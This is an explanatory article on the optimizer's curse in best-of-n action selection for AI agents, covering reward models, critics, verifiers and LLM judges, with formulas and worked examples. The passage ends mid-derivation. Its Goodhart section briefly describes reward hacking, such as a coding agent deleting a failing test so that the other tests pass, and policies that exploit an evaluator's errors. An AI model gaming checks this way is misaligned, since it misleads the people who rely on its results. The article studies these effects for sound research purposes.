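# Overestimation when learned judges and critics choose an AI agent's actions

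## How an AI agent picks an action by its score

An AI agent is a program in which a language model runs a command, edits a file or clicks a link, reads the result, and acts again until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. The same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, partly because it draws each action at random from many possible ones. One remedy is to let the model propose several actions at each step, have a second model score them, and run only the one with the highest score. But the scores are estimates and contain errors. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, have long studied how such errors affect which action is chosen and how accurate its score is. The same question now arises for agents that run on language models.

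### One step of a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a library that parses dates. It has read the bug report, opened two files and run the failing test. The model proposes five edits, each based on the same history of commands and outputs. An evaluator, meaning any learned model that scores actions, reads the history and the edits and gives each edit a number. The agent applies the edit with the highest number, discards the other four, reads the new test output and has the model propose five more.

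A change to a single file is easy to undo, so an agent could try all five edits and keep the one that works. But agents also start background processes, install packages and run long builds, which are harder to undo. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can reliably save and restore a Docker container (the sealed-off environment in which such agents usually work) in the middle of a task. Replaying all the earlier commands in a new container is slow and can end in a different state. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong package install, which changes the environment for every later command. Because many actions can't be tried and then reliably undone, the agent needs to estimate how good an action is before taking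 it.

Some notation makes the rest easier to follow. Number the candidates $i = 1, \dots, n$. The true quality $q_i$ of a candidate is its expected result by the standard that matters. For the date parser, $q_i$ is the chance that the bug ends up fixed if the agent makes edit $i$ and then carries on as it normally would. The score $s_i$ is the evaluator's estimate of that quality, and the two differ by an error $e_i$:

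$$s_i = q_i + e_i, \qquad \text{winner} = \arg\max_i s_i.$$

The expression "arg max" stands for the candidate at which the score is largest. A positive error means that the evaluator overrates the action. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, state the same rule for coding agents: at each step, execute the candidate to which the evaluator gives the highest value in view of the history so far. With invented numbers, the five edits might look like this:

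| Proposed edit | True quality $q_i$ | Error $e_i$ | Score $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add a check for empty input | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2. Replace the parser with another library | 0.40 | +0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3. Correct the month index | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 4. Catch the exception and return nothing | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5. Pin an older version of a dependency | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

The agent picks edit 2 because it has the highest score in the last column. The agent can't see true quality or error, which researchers can usually estimate only afterwards, by running the task to its end many times.

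### Four kinds of evaluator

What a score of 0.70 means depends on how someone built the evaluator. Four kinds are in common use.

A reward model learns from comparisons. People, or another AI model, look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the reward model until its numbers predict those marks. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the prediction depend only on the gap between two scores:

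$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}.$$

A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person marking prefers the higher-scored response, and a lead of 2 to an 88% chance. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey with the same title, likewise state that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. The preference scale has no natural zero, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing on its own. The equation $s_i = q_i + e_i$ applies to such a model only once somebody has fixed a zero and a unit for the scale.

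A critic, also called a Q-function, predicts the reward still to come. Its target is

$$Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \,\right],$$

the expected sum of rewards $r$ if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ at step $t$ and then keeps acting in its usual way. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent tasks usually pay a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has solved the task and 0 otherwise. In that case, as Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, note, a critic with $\gamma = 1$ predicts the probability of solving the task after the action in question. With $\gamma = 0.99$ a certain success twenty steps away is worth only about 0.82, so the number is a predicted return and no longer a plain probability. To train their critic,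 Zainullina and colleagues let software agents loose on 6,500 programming problems, collected 80,000 complete runs, and gave each run a 1 or a 0 according to whether it had solved its problem.

A verifier predicts whether a piece of work is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each school-level maths problem in a training set, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. This marking counts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning as correct, so the labels are slightly inaccurate. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, apply the idea to whole runs of a coding agent. Their model reads a run and answers YES or NO, and the score is the probability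 of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which deals with agents in physical or simulated surroundings, the verifier writes several separate yes-or-no verdicts on each proposed action, and the score is the fraction that are "yes".

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate, and it may not have been trained for it. The prompt gives the task, the criteria, the candidates and a grading scale. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 20 for agent runs, with 1 for incorrect, 10 for borderline and 20 for correct. Nothing in the prompt ties a grade of 14 to a 70% chance of success. Grades are also coarse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an ordinary judge gave both runs the same grade in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues break such ties by averaging all possible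 grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, whereas the ordinary method keeps only the most likely grade.

Kang and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to judge candidate actions. Pointwise judging scores each action separately, pairwise judging compares two actions at a time, and listwise judging chooses one action from the full list. For eight candidates, pointwise judging takes eight calls to the judge, pairwise judging takes 28 if it compares every pair, and listwise judging takes one. Pointwise scores fit the notation above directly. A listwise judge can still choose badly, but it returns no score that someone could misread.

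The literature uses these names less consistently than this account does. Shum and colleagues use "reward model" and "verifier" interchangeably for a model that reads code without running it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "critic" for a model that reads a stretch of an agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded, which is closer to a verifier. Checking what a model's score predicts is safer than relying on its label.

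### Best-of-n, for steps and for runs

The selection procedure is called best-of-n. It draws $n$ candidates from a model, scores each one, and keeps the candidate with the highest score. With $n = 1$, the evaluator has no effect. Cobbe and colleagues used $n = 100$ for their maths problems, but agents usually use fewer candidates. In *Best-of-Q*, Biré, Santos and Yuan (2026) have a web-browsing agent propose three actions at each step and let a critic choose among them. They also point out that no evaluator can select an action the model never proposed.

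For an agent, a candidate can be a single step or a complete run. Choosing among steps works as in the example of the five edits. Choosing among runs means letting the agent attempt the whole task $n$ times from the start, scoring the finished attempts and keeping one. A finished run has already succeeded or failed, and its score is an estimate of which happened. The score of a proposed step is a forecast, because the step's consequences haven't happened yet and depend on how well the agent acts afterwards.

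Zou and colleagues estimate that choosing among $n$ runs takes roughly $n$ times the resources of one run, plus the scoring. It also requires $n$ separate copies of the working environment. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on a user's own computer has no such copies, since that computer is the environment. Choosing at each step requires only one environment, because the agent executes only the winning action, but the selection is repeated throughout the task. With four candidates per step, the agents in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments took about 41 steps per attempt, so the evaluator typically evaluated about 160 proposals and selected about 40 of them in each attempt.

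An agent doesn't have to compare several actions at every step. In Zou and colleagues' system, the evaluator first scores the action the model would take by default. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the model proposes alternatives for the evaluator to rank. Across their main tests, the trained versions of this system compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps.

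### Rare actions and unfamiliar actions

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of an agent taking each possible action in a given situation. A language model that proposes actions is one such policy, called the base policy here. Adding an evaluator to choose among the proposals creates a different policy, even though the model stays the same. Bhandari and colleagues define the probability that the agent takes an action under this new policy as the probability that the action appears among the $n$ proposals and the evaluator then picks it. If the model proposes an action 2% of the time, the action has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once among eight independent proposals. If the evaluator always picks it when it appears, the agent will take it about 15% of the time.

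A rare action is one that the agent's own model, the base policy, seldom proposes. Rarity doesn't indicate whether an action is good, since a rare action may be a clever repair or a command that does nothing.

An evaluator's training distribution is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurred. An action unlike those examples is called "out-of-distribution". The mismatch can be severe. Wang and colleagues trained evaluators only on runs from coding benchmarks, where automatic tests decide success, and then applied them to work that agents had done for real users. The evaluators' AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.45 to 0.48, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

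An action that an agent rarely proposes can still be familiar to the evaluator scoring it, and a common action can be unfamiliar. Zou and colleagues deliberately trained their evaluator on actions from both weaker and stronger models. A strong agent may almost never propose a clumsy command typical of a weak model, yet the training data includes many like it. They also used the evaluator with an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions were not in the training data. Commands that are common for that agent therefore come from a source new to the evaluator. Similarly, Zainullina and colleagues used their critic to guide GPT-4o without training it on any GPT-4o runs. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, since two models that fix the same bug will often type similar commands, and selection still raised the success rate in both of these cases.

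### Believing the score and trusting the choice

In the table of five edits, the evaluator's errors inflated the winning score and led the agent to choose a worse edit. Edit 2 won with a score of 0.70 when it deserved 0.40, beating edit 3, which deserved 0.65. The winning score can be inflated even when the agent chooses correctly. If the evaluator had overrated edit 3 by 0.20 and left the other scores unchanged, edit 3 would have won with an inflated score of 0.85, and the agent would have made the right choice.

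Evaluators that choose about equally well can differ greatly in calibration, which is how closely their scores match actual rates of success. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that picked the best of several runs by a coding agent. They raised the agent's success rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but one was three times better calibrated than the other. A badly calibrated verifier might give a score of 0.9 to runs of which only 60% are correct. This may do no harm when picking the best run, as long as correct runs still score highest. It does harm when a program relies on the value of the score itself, as in the threshold scheme of Zou and colleagues, where an undeserved high score lets a poor action through without any comparison.

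Anyone who relies on this kind of selection therefore needs to know how far to trust the winner's score and how often errors change which candidate wins. The evaluator's average error over all candidates is not enough to judge the winner's score, because winners' scores tend to be too high even when that average is zero.

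## Why the highest score tends to be too high

The usual name for this effect comes from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which deals with business decisions. Analysts estimate the value of several projects, recommend the one with the highest estimate, and later find that it brought in less than they had forecast. Smith and Winkler showed that analysts should expect such disappointment on average, even if they aren't biased towards optimism. Harrison and March had studied the gap between outcome and estimate in 1984, calling it "postdecision surprise". In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that he and two colleagues independently published overlapping work on decision trees in 2007. Gelman, too, notes that the decision may be perfectly sensible even though the estimate is inflated.

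### Unbiased scores and a short proof

An evaluator is unbiased if its errors average zero for actions of any given quality. For example, its scores for edits that have a 40% chance of fixing the bug average 0.40. In symbols, $\mathbb{E}[s_i \mid q_1, \dots, q_n] = q_i$. This average is over actions of known quality, but the agent knows only the scores. When it picks the highest score, it selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. If ten edits are equally good, and the evaluator is as likely to overrate each one as to underrate it, independently of the others, then the highest score is too low only if all ten scores are too low, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024.

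Luck here refers to which candidates the evaluator's errors happen to favour. The errors are fixed, because a trained reward model normally gives the same input the same score every time.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Write $w$ for the winner and $b$ for the candidate that is truly best. Then

$$s_w - q_w \;\ge\; s_w - q_b \;\ge\; s_b - q_b.$$

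The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true quality than $b$, and the right one because no candidate has a higher score than $w$. The true qualities alone determine which candidate is $b$, so an unbiased evaluator's error on $b$ averages zero. The winner's average error is therefore zero or more. The proof doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, to be equally large for all candidates or to be independent.

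Writing out the difference in full gives a little more:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_w - q_w]}_{\text{inflation}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q_b - q_w]}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_w - s_b]}_{\text{winner's lead in score over } b}.$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so with unbiased scores, regret is never larger than inflation. Inflation can be large, however, even when regret is zero. For instance, if all the candidates are equally good, the agent can't choose badly, and all the inflation comes from the winner's lead in score.

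### How large the inflation is

In that case of equal candidates, if the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the inflation is $\sigma M_n$, where $M_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Smith and Winkler's values for $M_n$, which Ben-Haim reproduces, are 0.56 for two candidates, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 100 candidates, $M_n$ is about 2.5. If five edits each have a 50% chance of fixing the date parser, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10, the winner's score will average about 0.62.

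The growth is slow, and a simple formula limits it:

$$\text{inflation} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

For any $t > 0$, $e^{t \max_i e_i}$ is at most the sum of the $n$ terms $e^{t e_i}$, and for normal errors each term averages $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most $\frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so the bound also holds when the candidates differ in quality or their errors are correlated. It is a poor estimate for small $n$. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that for four candidates it gives $1.67\sigma$, when the true figure is $1.03\sigma$.

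Inflation shrinks as the candidates move apart, because luck then has more difficulty overturning the true order. Smith and Winkler simulated three candidates with true qualities $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$ and errors of standard deviation 1. The inflation figures they printed for this case in 2006 were wrong. After a reader alerted them, Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction, which traced the mistake to their simulation. Some of the rows are:

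| Separation $\Delta$ | Inflation as printed in 2006 | Corrected inflation | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1.0, the winner's score is too high by more than half a standard deviation of the errors, although the choice is right 73% of the time. The printed inflation of 0.22 was impossible. A wrong choice happens 27% of the time and loses at least 1.0, so regret is at least 0.27, and by the equation for inflation and regret, inflation can't be smaller than regret. The correction matters to anyone who works from the 2006 paper or a copy of its figures, such as Ben-Haim's 2019 notes, because the old numbers make the problem seem to nearly disappear once candidates differ noticeably.

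### When candidates differ in quality

An agent's proposals usually vary in quality, and nobody knows the spacing in advance. A common model treats true quality as random too. Let the candidates' true qualities be normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and let the errors be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, all independent. The scores then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and the winner's score is on average $M_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above $\mu$. Quality accounts for a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of any score's distance from the mean, and error accounts for the rest. Multiplying out gives

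$$\text{true gain} = \frac{\tau^2 M_n}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{\sigma^2 M_n}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},$$

where the true gain is how much better the winner is, on average, than a candidate picked at random. Hu and Tang note that the formula for the gain is the breeder's equation from genetics. A breeder who mates only the cows with the highest milk yield gets daughters that keep part of their mothers' lead, and the part they keep is the heritable share of the variation.

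If quality and error vary equally, with $\tau = \sigma = 1$, half of the winner's apparent lead is real:

| Candidates $n$ | Winner's score above the mean | True gain | Inflation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 |

Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the inflation from 1.09 to 1.77. It also raises the true gain by the same amount, so the agent does better with the larger pool even though its scores are less believable. Regret grows too, because the best of 100 candidates is so good that the agent loses more by missing it. The larger pool is still worth using unless the extra candidates take more resources than the added gain is worth.

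A noisier evaluator selects worse actions and gives them higher scores. With $\sigma = 3$ instead of 1, the winner of ten candidates scores 4.87 above the mean on average, more than twice as much as before, while its true gain drops from 1.09 to 0.49. A developer who compared the two evaluators by the scores of the actions they select would therefore keep the noisier one.

Hu and Tang tested these formulas on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and each version's score was its accuracy on a small set of questions. The test was clean because it used no learned evaluator, and the scores' errors came only from which questions happened to be in the set. To find each version's true quality, Hu and Tang also ran it on 600 other questions. They then split those 600, chose the best version in each round on one part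 and checked it on the other. With 16 questions for choosing, the winner's real lead over the average version of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The Gaussian formula predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.064, and a formula that used the actual spread of qualities had an error of 0.034. The Gaussian formula overestimated how reliable the scores were where a few rewrites were disastrously bad.

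In the same experiments, GEPA, a program that improves instructions by having a language model study its failures, returned an instruction for a question-sorting task that scored 38.8 percentage points above the starting point on the 16 questions used for selection. On fresh questions the improvement was 19.2 points, which is still substantial. On school-level maths, the selection score rose by 6.2 points but the score on fresh questions fell by 0.9. With 256 selection questions, the reported and real improvements differed by at most 3 points. The real improvements were about the same as with 16 questions, but GEPA had tried far fewer instructions because the larger set used up the budget faster. GEPA also reuses its questions throughout a run, which lets errors build up in ways that the formulas for a single choice don't cover.

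The claim that more candidates help depends on the errors being normal, or at least not prone to extreme outliers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*, analyse a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values. A larger pool can then hurt. For example, an evaluator might rank candidates perfectly except for a glitch that adds 100 points to a random 1% of them. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the true gain averages 1.39 with 10 candidates, because a glitch seldom occurs. With 100 candidates, at least one glitch occurs 63% of the time and a glitched candidate then always wins, so the average gain falls to 1.09. The glitch raises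 scores by one point on average, so subtracting one point from every score would make the evaluator unbiased but would not change its choices.

When scores are probabilities, the highest score is inflated less than the model predicts. Probabilities can't exceed 1, which limits the inflation, and an evaluator can't overrate an action that is certain to succeed.

### Errors that candidates share

So far, each candidate's error has been independent of the others. But an agent's proposals for one step all respond to the same history, so an evaluator that misinterprets that history will misjudge all of them. If it underestimates how hard a bug is, for example, it may add 0.20 to every edit's score. This shared error doesn't affect the ranking, because the differences between the scores stay the same.

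Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, always by the same fixed amount. When the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. When the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average inflation is zero. When the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high and its option is always chosen, which produces the largest inflation possible in this example.

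In the Gaussian model, each error can be split into a part $c$ shared by all candidates and a part $u_i$ specific to one candidate. If $\rho$ is the shared fraction of the error variance, the formulas still hold with $\sigma^2$ replaced by $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. With ten candidates and $\tau = \sigma = 1$, increasing $\rho$ from 0 to 0.75 raises the true gain from 1.09 to 1.38 and lowers the inflation from 1.09 to 0.34. Two evaluators with equally large errors can therefore differ considerably in how well they choose. In Hu and Tang's experiments, all four rewrites in a round were compared with the same current instruction, which gave them a common error. Only 44% to 60% of the error variance was specific to individual rewrites.

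Shared errors can still do harm. In the last example, the winner's score on any one step still includes the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 0.87, and these errors average out only over many steps. The whole shared error also affects any rule that compares a score with a fixed threshold, such as the rule Zou and colleagues' system uses to accept the default action. An error that only some of the candidates share doesn't cancel either. If three of the five edits import the same library and the evaluator overrates that library, the scores of those three rise together past the other two.

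### How the curse differs from related effects

Several other effects also make an agent's score too high, and people often confuse their names. The remedies differ, so it helps to have an example that distinguishes each effect from the others.

A lenient LLM judge might score every action a point too high. Such a uniform shift, whether lenient or harsh, doesn't change which candidate wins. Leniency can be measured by drawing one candidate at a time, scoring it, and comparing the scores with the true results. With a single candidate there is no selection and hence no optimizer's curse, so any average excess is leniency. When the winner is chosen from ten candidates, leniency adds to the optimizer's curse and harshness offsets it. In the Gaussian example with $\tau = \sigma = 1$, a harsh judge that lowers every score by 1.09 would give winners the right score on average, though it would be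 wrong about nearly every action it scored.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of things picked for an extreme measurement to look less extreme when measured again with independent errors. The winner's inflated score is one instance, but regression also happens at the bottom of the ranking. In the example with ten candidates, the lowest scorer's score is on average 2.18 below the mean, while its true quality is only 1.09 below. The evaluator underrates that action as much as it overrates the winner, but this error goes unnoticed because no agent takes the action.

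The term "winner's curse" originally described auctions. Thaler (1988) credits the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. They argued, in a passage quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*, that a company tends to win the oil tracts it has overvalued and lose those it has undervalued, even if its estimates are right on average. Thaler suggests auctioning a jar of coins to a class, where the winner will very probably bid more than the coins are worth and lose money. The jar is worth the same to everyone, so the loss comes entirely from paying a price based on one's own estimate. An agent that picks among five equally good edits also overestimates its choice, but it loses nothing because it doesn't pay a price based on that estimate. A bidder can protect itself by bidding less, whereas an agent that lowers all its scores by the same amount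 will still take the same action. Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers, including Hu and Tang, nevertheless use "winner's curse" for this overestimation even when there is no auction.

Goodhart's law, the broadest of these ideas, is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms. The regressional form is the optimizer's curse in slightly different terms. The measure is the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant add that this effect can't be avoided as long as the measure is inexact. The formulas above confirm this for the score, but selection still improves the true result when the noise is normal.

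Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the measure, or on something connected with it, and so breaks its link with the goal. Suppose good answers tend to be long because they contain more information, and a reward model has learned to favour length. Adding filler to a finished answer then raises its score without improving its quality, even if there are no other candidates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also uses answer length to illustrate the causal form, but in its example the reward model only selects among answers. Manheim and Garrabrant would not count that as causal, because on their account only an intervention produces the causal effect, while a mistaken view of the causes makes the regressional or extremal effect worse under selection. Gao, Schulman and Hilton expected the two forms to look alike in their experiments.

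In the adversarial form, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. Gao and his co-authors describe it, for language models, as a policy that actively manipulates the score. This comes close to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way the score's designers didn't intend. A typical case is a coding agent that deletes the failing test so that the remaining tests pass. The optimizer's curse doesn't require such behaviour, and arises even if the model that proposes the edits has had no contact with the evaluator. One way to separate the two is to train a model to raise an evaluator's scores and then let it propose a single action at each step. Best-of-n selection can't inflate the score of a lone candidate, so if the scores now exceed the true results by more than they did before training, the model has learned to exploit the evaluator's errors. The distinction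 isn't sharp, because training on a score is itself a long process of selection, and a model can learn to exploit errors without anything like an intention to deceive.

Extremal Goodhart occurs in cases where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. An evaluator trained on short patches may similarly fail on a patch of several thousand lines, and a search through many candidates is more likely to find one. Restricting the agent to patches like those in the evaluator's training data removes the extremal error but not the ordinary optimizer's curse.

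## Why rare and unfamiliar actions are overrated most

In the Gaussian examples so far, the evaluator's errors had the same typical size for every candidate. Real evaluators score some kinds of action much more accurately than others. This affects which action is chosen as well as its score, because the action with the least reliable score is the most likely to score far above its true quality.

### When inflation leaves the choice alone

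In the Gaussian model, the best estimate of a candidate's quality keeps only the part of its score's distance from the mean that reflects true quality:

$$\hat q_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(s_i-\mu).$$

If $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\sigma_i$ are the same for every candidate, this correction can't change the order of the scores. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = \sigma_i = 0.1$, it lowers scores of 0.70 and 0.65 to 0.60 and 0.575. The agent still takes the same edit, so its regret doesn't change.

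The inflated score still does harm when someone relies on its value. In the earlier example, five edits each have a 50% chance of fixing the date parser, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. Suppose the agent must ask a person before making any edit with less than a 60% chance of success. With one proposal, it would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With five, it would do so 58% of the time, because it acts on the highest score. A rule for when to stop searching has the same weakness. If the agent keeps proposing edits until one scores 0.70, it will stop after 44 proposals on average, with an edit no better than the first. And a developer who reports the winners' average score as the expected success rate will report 62% when the true rate is 50%.

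### A familiar action against an unfamiliar one

The evaluator's error can also vary more on some edits than on others. In this example, a familiar edit has true quality 0.6 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, while an unfamiliar edit has true quality 0.4 and an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. These standard deviations are roughly what would result from estimating the first edit's success rate from 25 test runs and the second's from one. Both errors are normal, independent and zero on average, so the evaluator is not biased toward either edit.

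Write $f$ for the familiar edit and $u$ for the unfamiliar one. The difference between the errors, $D = e_u - e_f$, has standard deviation

$$\theta = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.51.$$

The unfamiliar edit is worse by 0.2, so it wins when $D$ is larger than 0.2. Dividing this gap by $\theta$ gives $z = 0.2/0.51 \approx 0.39$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density, the unfamiliar edit wins with probability $\Phi(-z) \approx 0.35$.

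When it does win, $D$ averages $\theta\varphi(z)/\Phi(-z) \approx 0.54$. On average, the unfamiliar edit's own error accounts for a share $\sigma_u^2/\theta^2$ of this difference, which is 0.25/0.26, or 96%. The same reasoning applies when the familiar edit wins, except that its error accounts for only 4%. The average errors of the two kinds of winner are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[e_u \mid u \text{ wins}] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\theta}\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(-z)} \approx 0.52, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_f \mid f \text{ wins}] = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\theta}\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)} \approx 0.01.$$

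Weighting these by how often each edit wins gives an inflation of $\theta\varphi(z) \approx 0.19$. This is also the last term in the standard formula for the expected maximum of two normal variables:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(s_f, s_u)] = q_f\,\Phi(z) + q_u\,\Phi(-z) + \theta\,\varphi(z) \approx 0.53 + 0.19 = 0.72.$$

The winning edit scores 0.72 on average, but an accurate score would average 0.53. The agent picks the wrong edit in 35% of cases, and the wrong edit is worth 0.2 less than the right one, so the average regret is about 0.07. Almost all the overestimation comes from those cases.

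Changing only the spread of the unfamiliar edit's error gives this table:

| Error s.d. of unfamiliar edit | It wins | Its excess score when it wins | Inflation overall | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 23% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 1.00 | 42% | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Regret levels off because even a useless score makes the choice no worse than a coin toss, which would lose 0.10 on average. Inflation has no such limit, and it doubles between the last two rows while regret rises only slightly.

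Normal errors allow scores above 1, which no probability can reach, but the result doesn't depend on this. If the scores were success rates, measured from one run for the unfamiliar edit and 25 runs otherwise, the unfamiliar edit would have a 40% chance of scoring 1. It would then almost certainly have the highest score, which would be 0.60 too high.

When some scores tend to have larger errors than others, correcting the scores can reverse the ranking. Suppose the true qualities of edits average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a familiar edit scores 0.65 and an unfamiliar one scores 0.90, the formula for $\hat q_i$ gives 0.58 for the familiar edit and 0.52 for the unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar edit's score is weaker evidence of quality because scores for unfamiliar edits are often far too high or far too low.

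A noisy candidate's advantage grows with the size of the pool. If two edits are equally good, the noisier one wins half the time, because its error is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. If ten edits are equally good, and nine have an error spread of 0.1 while one has 0.5, the noisy one wins about 38% of the time instead of 10%. A candidate needs a large positive error to beat nine others, which the noisy one has far more often.

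### Why errors grow away from the training data

An evaluator learns from labelled examples, most of which show things that models do often. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error over the base model's own responses. Training on such responses reduces this error, but rare responses have little weight in the average. If one kind of edit makes up 1% of the samples, being wrong by a full point on every such edit adds only 0.01 to the evaluator's mean squared error. Actions that are rare for the base model are also often unfamiliar to the evaluator, because developers commonly train it on output from the same model or similar ones.

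A learned evaluator can make up for a shortage of labels by generalising from similar actions, but how well this works depends on which actions it has learned to treat as similar. A reward model converts text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the better and the worse response even after the model ranks them correctly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that this makes the sizes of the hidden states vary more and more. On prompts and responses unlike the training data, the sizes fell in a different range. Hong and colleagues regard this as the main reason reward models fail on new inputs. Training determines which of two familiar responses should score higher, but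 hardly constrains how large an unfamiliar response's score can be. Critics have a related problem with actions missing from their data.

Evaluators also learn to reward surface features that accompany quality in typical responses, such as length or numbered steps. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show a solution that their reward model ranked first out of 1,000. The problem states that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The solution sets out numbered steps with equations but halves David's amount instead of Sarah's, so it answers 50 pounds instead of 100. The same reward model ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer to another problem 976th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the failure,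 so the cases don't show how often it happens. They also argue that more labelling can't fully solve the problem, because good responses are fairly easy to collect but nobody can list every kind of bad response that might earn a high score.

### How a larger pool brings in rare flaws

Suppose 1% of a model's proposed edits share a flaw, such as silencing an error message without fixing its cause. The chance that a pool of $n$ independent proposals contains at least one such edit is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 10% for 10 proposals, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. These edits do no harm if the evaluator gives them low scores, but if it gives them its top score, the agent takes a flawed edit every time one appears.

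Let half of the ordinary edits work, and let the evaluator separate working edits from broken ones perfectly, apart from this flaw. Flawed edits never work. The agent then succeeds if the pool contains no flawed edit and at least one working one, which has probability $0.99^n(1 - 0.5^n)$:

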